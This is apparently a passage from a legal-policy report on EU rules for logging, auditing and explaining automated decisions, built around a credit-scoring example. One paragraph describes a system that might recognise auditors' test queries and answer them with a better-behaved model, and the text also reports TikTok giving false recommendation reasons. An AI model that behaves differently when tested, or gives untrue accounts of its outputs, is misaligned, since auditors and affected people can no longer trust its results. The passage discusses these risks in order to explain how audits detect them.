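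The difference between the two periods can leave a gap in the records. Suppose these duties had already applied to the refusal of 1 December 2026 and both companies kept their logs for the minimum period. They could delete the entry from June 2027, while the documentation for version 3.1 would have to be kept until at least 2036. If they did, an authority investigating in 2028 could read how the model worked in general but not which data it had used about this applicant. Disputes can go on for years, as CK's did over her phone contract, so a company that expects them should keep its logs for longer than six months.

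Annex IV requires much more detail about the rule than Article 12 requires about each decision. The technical documentation must describe the system's general logic, the main design choices with their rationale and assumptions, what the system optimises for, and the relevance of its different parameters. It must also cover the training data, the test results and the system's accuracy for particular groups of people. If the developer had a reason for awarding points for years at an address, the documentation should therefore include it. If a learning algorithm found that people who stayed longer at an address tended to pay their bills, the documentation may contain only that finding. The documents listed in Article 18 don't include the trained model itself, so a developer could keep them all for ten years and still be unable to run version 3.1.

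### Whether the log must contain the factors' contributions

Article 12 doesn't require a record of how much each factor contributed to an output. Its three purposes concern the system's safety and performance, and don't include explaining a decision to the person it affects. The legislators listed specific contents where they wanted them, as with biometric systems, but even that list doesn't include the reasons for a match.

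The need to monitor a risk doesn't by itself create a duty to record how much each factor contributed to each person's score. If a scoring model might disadvantage immigrants through the points for address, the provider would need to record how much those points matter, but it could do this with tests on thousands of applicants at a time.

The draft European standard on logging supports the narrower reading. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* reproduces part of the draft, including a note on what traceability means under Article 12. According to the note, the logs should allow an authority or the provider to verify that the system was working "in conformity with the version placed on the market" and within its intended purpose. The note doesn't mention the affected person. The score of 30 passes this test if version 3.1 calculated it correctly for a phone contract, even though the missed payment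 belonged to somebody else.

A company that keeps what it needs to rerun a decision doesn't have to record each factor's contribution in advance. When the applicant asks, it can load the old model and data, remove the missed payment, and see the score rise to 50. But if it sends the applicant Shapley values, it should also log the explanation as sent, together with the reference applicant or background sample used in the calculation. Hwang and colleagues found that repeating a SHAP calculation can put a different factor first, and a company that gives the applicant one leading factor and the court another will look dishonest even if both calculations were correct.

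### From the developer to the applicant

Article 13 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that deployers can interpret its output, and to supply instructions for use. The instructions cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and human oversight. Where applicable, they also describe any features that help explain the system's output and how deployers can interpret that output. Where relevant, they explain how to collect, store and read the logs. For the credit model, useful instructions might state that a score of 30 corresponds to a certain share of unpaid contracts, and that the model can't detect when two people with the same name share a file.

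Information can go missing at every step between the developer and the applicant. The developer's reasons for the address points are in the technical documentation, which authorities can demand but the developer doesn't have to give to deployers. The instructions contain a general description, and they have to cover explanations only "where applicable", so a developer can write little about them if the system can't produce any.

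Information is lost again when the supplier sends the phone company the score of 30 without the register entry or the leading factors. The phone company only has to keep the logs that are under its control, and if the model runs on the supplier's servers, those logs may contain only the score, the threshold and the refusal. The two companies also need a shared request number. If the supplier files the score under its own reference and the phone company files the refusal under a customer number, neither can prove that the two entries belong together, even if both logs are complete and accurate.

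The last step is the letter. Article 26 requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them, but it doesn't require deployers to send the log entry. To get anything more, people have to use their rights to an explanation and to a copy of their data. The phone company could prevent most of these losses with a contract requiring the supplier to send the request number, the data sources and the main factors with each score.

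### Traceability as an engineering requirement

The computer scientist Joshua Kroll made the most developed case for such records in *Outlining Traceability* (2021). Because accountability is a relation, an engineer can't simply build it into a program. Kroll proposes starting from traceability, which engineers can break down into requirements and match with existing tools. For Kroll, traceability covers how and why people built the system as well as what it did, so a log of outputs is only a small part of it.

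In the example, a programmer can implement "every change to the formula must carry a date, a name, a reason and a test result", but not "the supplier must answer for the extra ten points". A regulator can check whether the supplier recorded these details, and an employee who has to write down a reason for the deduction may notice that there isn't one. This makes Kroll's approach more demanding than Article 12 alone and closer to Article 12 and Annex IV together. Kroll also acknowledges that the available tools fall short of what traceability requires, including in how well people understand the records.

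Those gaps lead to the usual objection that companies may collect enormous logs nobody can use. A supplier that calculates 100,000 scores a day and records twelve fields for each produces 438 million fields a year. Storing them is cheap. It is easy to use them to find out why one applicant was refused if the log has a request number and the old model still runs, but otherwise it may be impossible.

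The draft international standard on logging, *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, acknowledges in its introduction, reproduced by iTeh Standards, that developers "cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running" and that what is relevant can change later. Logging also costs money and can slow a system down. The value of logs depends on whether people can interpret them and have procedures for acting on them.

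Pathak (2026), in *TRACE*, describes a fraud detection system that processed 50,000 transactions a day with 98.46% accuracy and whose monitoring reports showed no problems. Auditors then asked why the system had refused one particular transaction. The team had SHAP and LIME installed, but for 23% of decisions, and 62% of the riskiest ones, neither tool produced an explanation that met the required quality. Pathak attributes this to gradual changes in the data that nobody had measured.

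This is one author's account of an unnamed system, judged by a measure that Pathak invented. The figures also don't fit together well, since the reported growth of 0.8 percentage points a week would add about 42 points over the year of the study, not 23. The auditors' method is still good. A supplier can pick a few refusals at random from six months ago and check whether its staff can reconstruct them within a day. That would reveal a missing model file or a useless reference number long before a court asks for the records.

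### Standards for logging

The AI Act leaves most of the detail about logs to technical standards. A provider that follows a standard is presumed to comply only after the Commission has reviewed the standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal. By December 2026 the Commission had cited none of the standards on logging or transparency.

The only cited standard is EN 18286, on quality management. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), from CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies responsible, presents it as part of a broader suite for high-risk systems. EN 18286 helps developers organise their procedures, but a developer who wants to know which fields belong in a credit log needs the draft standards.

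Two draft standards deal with logging. The European one, prEN 18229-1, went out for comments in May 2026. The international one, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached the final draft stage by June, according to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026). Smith explains that the international standard supplies the technical specification and the European one connects it to the AI Act.

The international draft is the more concrete of the two. *EU AI Act* (2025), an article by the German technology association VDE, summarises an earlier version. In that version, the software makes entries during normal operation, when automated monitoring detects something, and when a human intervenes. Entries contain times, components, details of errors and, where privacy permits, user identities. The draft's triggers also include user requests and their outcomes, unusual inputs and signs of unwanted bias, but its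 list of contents doesn't include the reasons behind an output. It doesn't prescribe a format, so two suppliers could both comply with logs that are hard to compare.

Under the European draft, the provider determines how much traceability its system needs from the harm it could cause. If the harm is irreversible, the provider has to keep logs until someone can identify the harm and trace its origin, which may take much longer than six months. This rule probably wouldn't help the phone applicant, because the company can reverse its refusal by offering the contract. It might help someone who lost a home after being wrongly refused credit, although the draft counts damage to property only when it leads to injury or interferes with fundamental rights.

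Two further parts cover transparency and human oversight. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists the transparency part, prEN 18229-2, as a draft of requirements and guidance, so it should go further than the ISO taxonomy of 2025. According to the German standards body DIN (2026), the human oversight part was open for comments in Germany until 7 October 2026.

These standards will be late and may not arrive before the duties begin. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the European standards bodies adopted exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026, including a small group to finish the six most delayed drafts. The logging standard is now expected to be published on 30 May 2027. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system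 for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) shows that EN 18286 took three months from adoption in July to citation in October. At the same pace, developers would have the logging standard about three months before the duties begin.

The Commission proposed in November 2025 to make the start of the high-risk rules depend on the availability of standards and other support, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), a trade union publication. The adopted amendment sets fixed dates instead, so the duty to log will begin even if the standard isn't ready.

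The drafting of these standards is itself rather opaque. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The group argued that harmonised standards are part of EU law, that a few large companies dominate the drafting, and that the public should know whom the experts work for and be able to read the meeting minutes. The European Commission replied that it sends officials to the meetings as observers and reviews the finished standards, but can't dictate their technical content. It had earlier told the group that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations.

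The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the decision of 25 November, found no maladministration. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, accepted that the Commission holds the standards bodies to account and reviews the substance of their work, but suggested several ways to encourage more openness. The public request, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), followed two days later. The suggestions don't bind the standards bodies, which are private organisations. Their committees can decide, among other things, whether a credit log should contain the leading factors or only the version number. For now, an applicant who wants to see what they have drafted on human oversight can buy the text from DIN, at prices starting at 105.20 euros.

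## Audits, and how auditability differs from explanation

The log of one refused phone contract helps to reconstruct that refusal. Someone with the logs of several thousand applications can also find out whether the system treats people lawfully overall. In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) define an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically of whether something complies with standards fixed in advance. A system is *auditable* if someone other than its operator can carry out such an evaluation. Auditability depends on the organisation as well as the software. The phone company's formula is simple, but if the company deletes its records, nobody can audit how it used the formula.

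An audit needs a standard, an auditor, access, tests, a finding and a consequence. For the phone company, the standard might be that its scoring must not put people born abroad at an unjustified disadvantage. The auditor could be a consultancy, a regulator or a research group. It would have access to a year of applications, compare approval rates for people born abroad and other applicants, and report the difference as its finding. The consequence could be an order to change the formula. An auditor without a standard can only describe the system, and the company can ignore a finding that has no consequence.

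Companies also audit themselves. Verma and colleagues note that internal audits help developers improve a product before release, but that outsiders rarely see the results and tend not to regard them as independent. External auditors have more credibility, but if they arrive only after release, the system may already have harmed people.

### What an auditor can learn at each level of access

| Access | What the auditor can do | What remains uncertain |
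|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Submit invented applicants and compare their scores | Whether real applicants get the same model, and who they are |
| Records of past decisions | Compare groups of real applicants and replay single refusals | How the system would treat applicants unlike any so far |
| Source code | Read rules that programmers wrote, and find mistakes in them | What a learned model picked up from data |
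| Weights (a model's learned parameters) | Run a private copy as often as necessary and study its internals | Where a pattern came from |
| Training data | Trace a pattern to past customers, and see who is missing | What the company knew and intended |
| Internal documents | Learn why the company chose its factors and threshold | Whether the documents describe the real system |

An auditor can learn a lot about a simple rule by querying it. Suppose the auditor shortens an invented applicant's stay from five years to one, and the score falls by 8 points. The auditor then restores the stay and adds a missed payment, and the score falls by 10. Only making both changes at once, which lowers the score by 28 points instead of 18, would reveal that the rule deducts an extra 10 points for the combination. A model with 20 factors has 190 pairs to test and 1,140 groups of three.

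A company might also recognise the auditor's queries and answer them with a better-behaved model, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars reduced their emissions when the software detected a test. The auditor can guard against this by comparing the answers with the scores logged for real applicants.

A neural network's source code is less informative than it sounds, because it contains the instructions for multiplying and adding, which stay the same whatever the network has learned. The weights contain what it learned, but experts can interpret them differently. Lan and colleagues warn that choosing a different metric can reverse the ranking of a model's important components. An auditor with the weights will therefore often learn more by running the model than by trying to interpret it.

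### Comparing approval rates

Suppose the auditor gets the records of 2,000 applicants. The company approved 700 of the 1,000 born in the country and 500 of the 1,000 born abroad. The approval rates are 70% and 50%, so their ratio is 0.50 / 0.70 = 0.71. As a rule of thumb for hiring, US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign that a procedure disadvantages a group, but EU law has no fixed threshold.

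Chance is very unlikely to explain this difference. If the company approved both groups at the same rate of 60%, two samples of 1,000 applicants would rarely differ by more than 4 or 5 percentage points. With only ten applicants in each group, seven approvals against five would give the same ratio, but that could easily happen by chance.

No explanation of a single refusal would show this difference. The supplier can correctly tell the refused applicant in a letter that a missed payment and a recent move lowered her score, but the letter will cover only her case. Nor can an applicant learn from the ratio why the company refused her, since the company also refused 300 people born in the country.

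The auditor can look for the source of the gap by dividing the applicants according to their time at the address:

| Time at the address | Approved, born in the country | Approved, born abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Two years or more | 600 of 750 (80%) | 200 of 250 (80%) |
| Under two years | 100 of 250 (40%) | 300 of 750 (40%) |
| All applicants | 700 of 1,000 (70%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) |

Applicants who have lived in one place for similar lengths of time have the same approval rate wherever they were born. The gap in approval rates arises entirely because three quarters of the applicants born abroad moved recently, compared with one quarter of the others. The formula doesn't use birthplace, so changing the birthplace on invented applications would not have revealed the gap.

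This doesn't clear the company, because under EU equality law a neutral rule that puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage can be indirect discrimination unless the company can justify it. Birthplace is only a rough stand-in for ethnic origin, so a court would want better data. To judge whether the deduction is justified, the auditor has to ask whether recent movers leave more bills unpaid. The company knows this only for the 400 recent movers it accepted, who probably had higher incomes or cleaner records than the 600 it refused. If those 400 paid as reliably as everyone else, that would count against the deduction but wouldn't settle whether it is justified.

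The auditor also needs to know where the applicants were born to run the test. The phone company doesn't ask for this on its form, and a company that avoids collecting sensitive data won't find out about such gaps. The auditor would have to survey the applicants or match them with other records.

### Assessments and investigations under the AI Act

A provider has to show through a *conformity assessment* that a high-risk system meets the AI Act's requirements before it can sell the system. Under Article 43, the provider of a credit scoring model carries out this assessment itself. It checks its quality management, compares its technical documentation with the requirements, and verifies that it developed the system as documented.

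A *notified body* is an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to make such assessments. Notified bodies mainly assess biometric systems and products such as medical devices. Article 43 leaves systems for hiring, education and welfare to the provider's internal control, although Verma and colleagues describe notified bodies as evaluating these too.

Self-assessment is cheap, and the developer knows the model better than an outside auditor does. But the developer also chooses the tests and reports the results. Even a careful developer couldn't calculate the ratio of 0.71 before selling the model, because it depends on the phone company's threshold and on who applies. If the company accepted everyone with a score of at least 25, both approval rates would be higher and the gap might be much smaller.

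Outside authorities can examine a system later. Article 74 gives market surveillance authorities full access to a high-risk system's documentation and to its training, validation and testing data. They can demand the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and tests based on the data and documents have proved insufficient. Article 77 lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, obtain the documentation the Act requires. If the documents aren't enough to establish a breach, these bodies can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test of the system.

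This order of access suits the phone example, because an equality body investigating complaints from immigrants would learn more from testing the model on applicants' data than from reading its code. But somebody has to start an investigation. The Act doesn't require regular independent audits of a credit model, so a gap in approval rates could persist for years if nobody complained to an authority with the staff to look into it.

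### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

The Digital Services Act requires audits only of online platforms and search engines that at least 10% of the EU's population use each month. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, records that the European Commission added ChatGPT to the list of these services in August 2026, as a search engine, along with Roblox and Reddit. Under Article 37, each company with a service on the list must hire an independent auditor at least once a year. The auditor's opinion on each duty can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. According to Google's report on its second audit, the last two should come with recommendations and, where applicable, deadlines.

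Nineteen companies published the first reports at the end of 2024, according to *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) by the DSA Observatory, a research project at the University of Amsterdam. The third round of reports is now out. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) call such documents lengthy and often hard to understand, and describe a searchable library where people can ask an AI assistant about them.

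KPMG (2026), itself one of the auditors, found that positive opinions rose from 72% in the first year to 79% in the second, while negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. The rest were positive with comments, so these shares apparently exclude the duties on which auditors gave no opinion. In the second year, KPMG found more negative opinions on content moderation than on any other subject.

Auditors can give a positive opinion on little evidence. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) analysed the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The law bans platforms from showing advertising based on profiling to users they know "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. YouTube passed after its auditors wrote that it distinguished minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", though they gave no figures or method. Meta also passed, but its auditors took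 a user's stated age as reasonable certainty, which makes the duty easy to meet because children can lie about their age.

TikTok's auditors were more candid about a different duty, on users' control over recommendations. They wrote that they couldn't get enough evidence about all the year's changes to the recommender systems, and they gave TikTok a negative conclusion. Solarova and colleagues see a pattern in which auditors who admit the limits of their tests reach negative conclusions, while unsupported claims pass. Four reports are a small sample, and the confidential versions may contain better evidence. But the DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* found something similar for a simpler duty, to let influencers label their advertising. All eight platforms passed, although their auditors interpreted the duty differently and tested it with unequal rigour.

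Solarova and colleagues trace the problem to methods from financial auditing, such as inspecting documents and interviewing managers. These methods suit systems that stay the same between inspections. They also want auditors to simulate users, for instance by creating accounts for minors and recording which adverts appear.

Better tests wouldn't remove the auditor's dependence on the client. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) uses X, formerly Twitter, as its main example. X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only one in the first round to give negative opinions on a platform's handling of systemic risks, such as threats to public debate. X declined to follow the recommendations, citing the European Commission's continuing investigation among its reasons, and hired BDO for the second round. BDO gave no opinion on duties that the Commission was investigating.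 This follows guidance from an industry group, which reasons that the Commission may have evidence the auditor hasn't seen.

Albert objects that auditors then say nothing where scrutiny matters most. Changing auditors is legal and can protect independence. The Commission can also act without an auditor's permission, and in December 2025 it fined X 120 million euros for breaching transparency duties. But a company has little to fear from an audit if it can replace a critical auditor with a more reticent one.

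### The BOSCO judgment

Some outsiders want to inspect a system themselves instead of relying on an official auditor. In Spain, a program called BOSCO decides who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. Suppliers enter an applicant's details, and the program returns a green or red flag, usually without reasons. FSFE's *The social value of the freedom to study source code* (2026) reports that the scheme approved close to 1.5 million when existing recipients had to reapply by the end of 2018. About 2.4 million had received the discount before, and an estimated 4.5 million met the criteria. Many people may never have applied, so these figures don't prove a software fault. But BOSCO also refused a widowed pensioner because of her income, although her status entitled her to the discount whatever her income.

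Civio, a Spanish transparency organisation, asked for the source code in 2018. According to Civio (2025), the national transparency council granted it the technical documentation and test results in 2019 but withheld the code, and two courts upheld the refusal. On 11 September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court overturned those rulings and ordered the government to give Civio access to the code (Tribunal Supremo, *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025*, 2025).

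The government had argued that disclosure would infringe its intellectual property and help hackers. The court replied that neither risk automatically justifies secrecy, and weighed each against the public interest. Copyright counted for less because the state had written the program for a public purpose and wasn't selling it. Disclosure makes any program somewhat easier to attack, so treating that risk as decisive would abolish access to code. In favour of disclosure, BOSCO gave no reasons, an error in it could affect thousands of people, and no independent authority supervised such programs. The court held that a description of what the program does was not enough, because only the code would let Civio check in detail whether it followed the law.

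The court didn't order the government to publish the code. It suggested the government could limit the risks by forbidding Civio to pass the code on or by requiring confidentiality. The court said only that transparency "may require, on occasion" access to source code, so Civio goes too far when it says the ruling now applies to any public algorithm that affects citizens. FSFE, which campaigns for free software, acknowledges that the precedent is limited to Spain. A private phone company could also make a stronger case for protecting its formula than the state could for BOSCO.

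Tahirí Moreno (2025), in *La transparencia algorítmica en la Administración Pública*, welcomes the ruling but thinks Civio didn't need the code. The law sets fixed conditions for the discount, so an applicant who meets them and is refused has already proved the error. On this view, the real failures were that the program gave no reasons and that no official compared its refusals with the applications. Access to code can't make up for missing reasons, because most people couldn't read it. The Supreme Court similarly noted that the GDPR's duty to explain automated decisions isn't the same as a duty to hand over code, though it doesn't rule out disclosing the code.

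Civio's history partly supports this criticism. Its *Towards transparency of automated decisions* states that Civio exposed significant errors in BOSCO in 2019, six years before it won access to the code, which it wants so that it can find any others. But people who assume a refusal is correct may not complain, so relying on complaints can miss errors. Suppose a program checks income first and stops if it is above the limit, before reaching the rule for widowed pensioners. Anyone who reads the code can see that the program will refuse every widowed pensioner above the limit, including those who don't complain. The court is therefore right about what it takes to check the whole program, though Tahirí Moreno is also right about what a refused person needs.

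Even an auditor who reads code fluently can't tell from it whether the tax office supplied the right income or whether the government runs the version it disclosed. The phone company's source code would contain the extra deduction for recent movers, but it wouldn't show that three quarters of the applicants born abroad are recent movers, so nobody could calculate the ratio of 0.71 from the code alone. Tahirí Moreno also accepts that machine learning systems raise different problems, because their rules don't come from a statute that an applicant can look up.

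### Whether a system can have one property without the other

| | Explanation | Auditability |
|---|---|---|
| Object | One decision about one person | A system's behaviour across many decisions, and the organisation running it |
| Addressee | The person affected | An auditor, authority or court, sometimes a researcher |
| Trigger | Usually a request after the decision | A schedule, a planned sale or a suspicion |
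| Evidence | The person's data, the deciding factors and what would have changed the result | Logs, tests, data, models, code and internal documents |
| Treatment of secrets | The company may leave out the formula, and an authority or court settles disputes | The auditor sees secrets but has to keep them |
| Typical failure | A true but selective account | A vague standard, a weak test or a dependent auditor |

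Verma and colleagues treat auditability as separate from explainability, so an auditor can evaluate a system even if no one can explain it. For example, the auditor could calculate the approval rates of 70% and 50% for a neural network just as easily as for the formula, and an authority could order the company to reduce the gap.

But Verma and colleagues also list the opacity of complex models among the main obstacles to auditing. Dividing the applicants by time at the address quickly revealed the source of the gap because the formula has only three factors. With 20 factors, each either high or low, there would be 1,048,576 possible combinations, far too many to compare using 2,000 applicants. The auditor might find a gap without finding its cause, and the company would then struggle to justify or remove the gap. An auditor can therefore check the results of an unexplainable system, but is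 much less able to check its reasons. Auditing results may be enough to enforce a limit on error rates, but it is a poor way to enforce a ban on using a certain factor.

It is easier to imagine explanation without auditability. A company could send every refused applicant an accurate letter about the deciding factors, keep no records and turn all auditors away. Each applicant could use this explanation to contest the refusal, but nobody could test the system as a whole. Such testing matters because a company can make explanations look acceptable while its system discriminates.

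Even a large collection of explanations doesn't amount to an audit. If a consumer group collected 500 refusal letters, it would soon notice how often they cited a recent move, which would be a good reason to investigate. But the group couldn't calculate approval rates, because accepted customers seldom ask for explanations, and it would have to rely on the letters being accurate.

Outsiders sometimes need an audit to check whether explanations are true. Solarova and colleagues cite research on TikTok, which tells users why it recommends a video. TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed to test accounts that had never commented on anything. The researchers knew this was false because they had created the accounts and knew their entire history. An ordinary user who comments now and then would have no reason to doubt it.

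## Duties to prove compliance, give reasons and answer for harm

Someone who suspects that software treated them unlawfully seldom has the evidence, because the organisation that used it holds the logs, the model and the records about other people. European law compensates in several ways. Under the GDPR, a company must prove that it complied. A public authority must give reasons for its decisions, and in some lawsuits a court may presume what the victim can't prove. These rules require different kinds of transparency, and only some require tracing the factors behind a decision.

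### Proof of compliance under the GDPR

Article 5(1) of the GDPR lists the principles for handling personal data, such as lawfulness, fairness and accuracy. Article 5(2), quoted by the Court of Justice of the European Union in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023), requires the controller to follow these principles and "be able to demonstrate compliance" with them. The GDPR calls this duty "accountability". Article 24 also requires controllers to take technical and organisational measures suited to the risk, and to be able to show that their processing complies with the regulation.

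The Court of Justice has held that the controller must prove compliance. In 2022 it ruled that a Latvian tax authority, which had demanded data on car advertisements, had to prove it had tried to keep the amount of data to a minimum. In December 2023 it applied the same reasoning to Bulgaria's revenue agency, after hackers published data on more than six million people. The agency had to prove that its security was appropriate, though the leak alone didn't prove that it was inadequate.

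In the phone example, this helps the applicant who says that the missed payment belongs to someone else. The supplier has to show that it took reasonable steps to keep its data accurate. It could produce register entry 99-1307 and the details it used to match that entry to the applicant, but a match by name alone would be a weak defence. A trace showing that the missed payment lowered the score by 20 points doesn't help settle this dispute, because the formula deducts the same points whoever missed the payment.

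A company must prepare some of the proof before it makes its first decision. Article 35 requires an impact assessment when a company plans to evaluate people systematically and extensively by automated means and to base significant decisions on the results. The company must describe the processing, assess whether it is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks to people and plan measures against them. The phone company would have to ask whether it needs to know how long people have lived at an address, and what happens when two people share a name. From December 2027, Article 27 of the AI Act will also require deployers of credit scoring systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights.

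An impact assessment is mostly a forecast. The company might write that the deduction for recent movers poses a low risk to immigrants, and only an audit of real applications would reveal approval rates of 70% and 50%. The GDPR doesn't require the company to publish the assessment, so the applicant may never see it. Proof of compliance therefore depends mainly on records, and on audits where fairness is in doubt.

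### The fine against Uber

On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of 824,990,000 euros against Uber for its automated decisions about drivers. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covers events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software temporarily deactivated accounts if it flagged possible fraud or if customer ratings were too low, and permanently deactivated accounts whose ratings stayed low. The authority found that this breached the prohibition in Article 22, and that Uber had breached Article 13 by telling drivers too little about the automated decisions. Uber has stopped the violations and appealed against the fine, and no court has given a final ruling.

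The French authority, CNIL, worked on the case with its Dutch counterpart. Its *Automated decisions* (2026) attributes the finding on Article 22 to the "complete absence of human intervention" in the deactivations. In a statement quoted in ABC News's *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), Uber replied that regulators had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago", and that the company now provides human reviews and lets drivers appeal. These changes could help reduce the fine, but they don't make the earlier deactivations lawful.

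Uber's main violation was suspending drivers without a human making the decision, and a better explanation would not have remedied that. The software suspected some drivers of taking detours to inflate fares, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*. Suppose Uber had told such a driver, accurately and in full, that three of their last 40 trips had been much longer than the suggested route and that with two the account would have stayed open. The driver could have replied that a road was closed, but the decision would still have been unlawful because no human had made it. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that "these decisions should have been looked at first by a human being", according to PPC Land (2026).

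Uber could have cured the breach of Article 13 with a clear general notice, without tracing the factors behind each deactivation. The authority has not published how much of the fine is for each breach, so outsiders cannot tell how much lower the fine would have been with a proper notice.

An explanation would have mattered more if the contract exception had allowed Uber to automate the deactivations. A driver would then have needed to know about the three long trips in order to contest the result. An explanation is therefore one condition for a lawful automated decision, but it can't replace the others.

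Records would have been Uber's best evidence. Stanciuc reports that Uber says it has never automated a permanent deactivation. *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports only that the company has stopped automating them. A log of the human reviews could settle the matter, but working out how the software weighed a driver's ratings could not. PPC Land reports that the Dutch authority argued in draft guidance from March 2025 that reviewers need real power to overrule the software. If the log covered several thousand deactivations and no reviewer had ever reversed one, a court could reasonably doubt that the reviewers had that power.

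PPC Land calculates that the fine is about 46% of the legal maximum of 4% of worldwide turnover. The final amount could be lower. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis in which close to 40% of the 7.1 billion euros in GDPR fines announced by then had been annulled or were under challenge. The case might also have looked different under the European Commission's proposed version of Article 22, as PPC Land suggests, but Uber would still have had to show that the deactivations were necessary for its contracts with drivers or fell under another exception.

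### Reasons from public authorities

A public authority needs a legal basis for refusing someone a benefit or permit, whereas a phone company can mostly choose its customers. Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights obliges the EU's own institutions to give reasons for their decisions. The Court of Justice treats this duty as a general principle that also binds national authorities when they apply EU law. Article 47 of the Charter guarantees an effective remedy before a court. As de Streel and colleagues point out, older duties like these cover algorithmic decisions as well as any others.

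The Court explained how the two rights are connected in a 1987 case about a Belgian football trainer, Georges Heylens. The French ministry had refused to recognise his diploma, and its only stated reason was a committee's negative opinion, which itself gave no reasons. The Court held that people must be able to find out why an authority refused them, so that they can defend their rights and decide whether it is worth going to court. An authority that writes "the system gave you 30 points" does much the same as the ministry did.

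Such reasons must include the facts and the legal grounds for a decision. If software made the decision, the authority therefore needs both a trace to identify the facts that determined the result and a justification to show which law makes them relevant.

### Passenger data and self-learning systems

In *Ligue des droits humains*, case C-817/19, decided in June 2022, the Court considered software that nobody can explain. An EU directive requires airlines to send passenger records to national police units, which search them for people who might be involved in terrorism or serious crime. The software compares the records with databases and with criteria set in advance, such as suspicious travel patterns. The Court noted that in 2018 and 2019, human review found that at least five out of six people flagged by the software were false matches.

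The Court held that "pre-determined" criteria rule out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human review. Its second reason was that, because AI is opaque, "it might be impossible to understand the reason why" a program flagged a passenger (quoted in Rotenberg, 2022). Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that the Court was concerned this could deprive people of the effective judicial protection guaranteed by Article 47.

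Rotenberg sees the judgment as a red line for machine learning. That reading is too broad if it means a ban on every learned model, since the Court was interpreting the word "pre-determined" in one directive and wrote only that opacity "might" prevent understanding. A model that developers train once and then leave unchanged doesn't alter its own criteria. But the Court's reason about opacity could still apply to it, because a neural network can be just as hard to understand when it no longer changes.

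The Court also said that the authorities may keep the criteria secret during the administrative procedure, but the passenger must be able to understand how the criteria and the programs work, well enough to decide whether to sue. If the passenger sues, the judge must be able to examine the criteria, how the programs work and all the evidence. The passenger must be able to examine them too, except where state security is at stake. A log showing only that version 3.1 flagged the passenger at 14:02 would not be enough, because the judge must be able to see why the program did so.

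### The French rule on parameters and weights

French law states the contents of such an explanation more precisely. Since 2017, an authority that bases a decision about a person on an algorithm has had to mention this in the decision and, if the person asks, provide in an intelligible form

- how much the algorithm contributed to the decision, and in what way,
- the data it processed and where they came from,
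- its parameters and, where applicable, their weighting, as applied to the person's situation, and
- the operations it carried out.

Suppose a French town offers subsidised phone contracts and uses the company's formula. The town would have to tell the applicant how many points each factor added or deducted, including the joint deduction, and name the source of the missed payment. "Parameters" in the rule means factors, as it does in the Digital Services Act. The rule covers both fully automated decisions and those in which an official used the score, so it is broader than Article 22 of the GDPR.

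In 2018 the French parliament allowed authorities to fully automate more decisions, provided they understand the algorithm well enough to explain in detail how they applied it to the person. France's constitutional court, the Conseil constitutionnel, upheld this in its *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018*. It concluded that an authority can't base a decision solely on an algorithm that may revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval. An authority also can't rely solely on an algorithm if disclosing how it works would reveal a protected secret. In a private credit dispute, by contrast, a court or authority weighs trade secrets against the person's right to an explanation.

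The French rule comes closest in European law to a general duty of factor tracing, because it explicitly covers weights and links them to the individual case. The GDPR requires companies to explain the procedure and principles they "actually applied", but doesn't mention weights. The Austrian authority ordered KSV1870 to disclose the influence of individual data on a score, but that order concerned a single agency.

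The rule still has gaps. It doesn't apply to private companies, so CK could not have used it against her mobile operator. An authority could use the words "where applicable" to argue that its neural network has no weighting to disclose. The rule doesn't prescribe a method either, so a town that calculates Shapley values could attribute 15 or 20 points to the missed payment, depending on the reference applicant it uses. A fully automated decision is void if the authority fails to mention the algorithm, but a vague answer about the weights doesn't automatically void it.

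French law makes an exception for universities, which may keep the algorithms they use to sort applications secret to protect the deliberations of their admissions staff, provided that applicants can ask about the criteria and the educational reasons for a refusal. A students' union challenged this exception. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020* (2020) explains that the exception was upheld, but that each university must publish its criteria after the admissions round and state how far it used an algorithm. An applicant can therefore find out that mathematics grades were considered, but not how much they counted in their own case.

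### Presumptions in product liability

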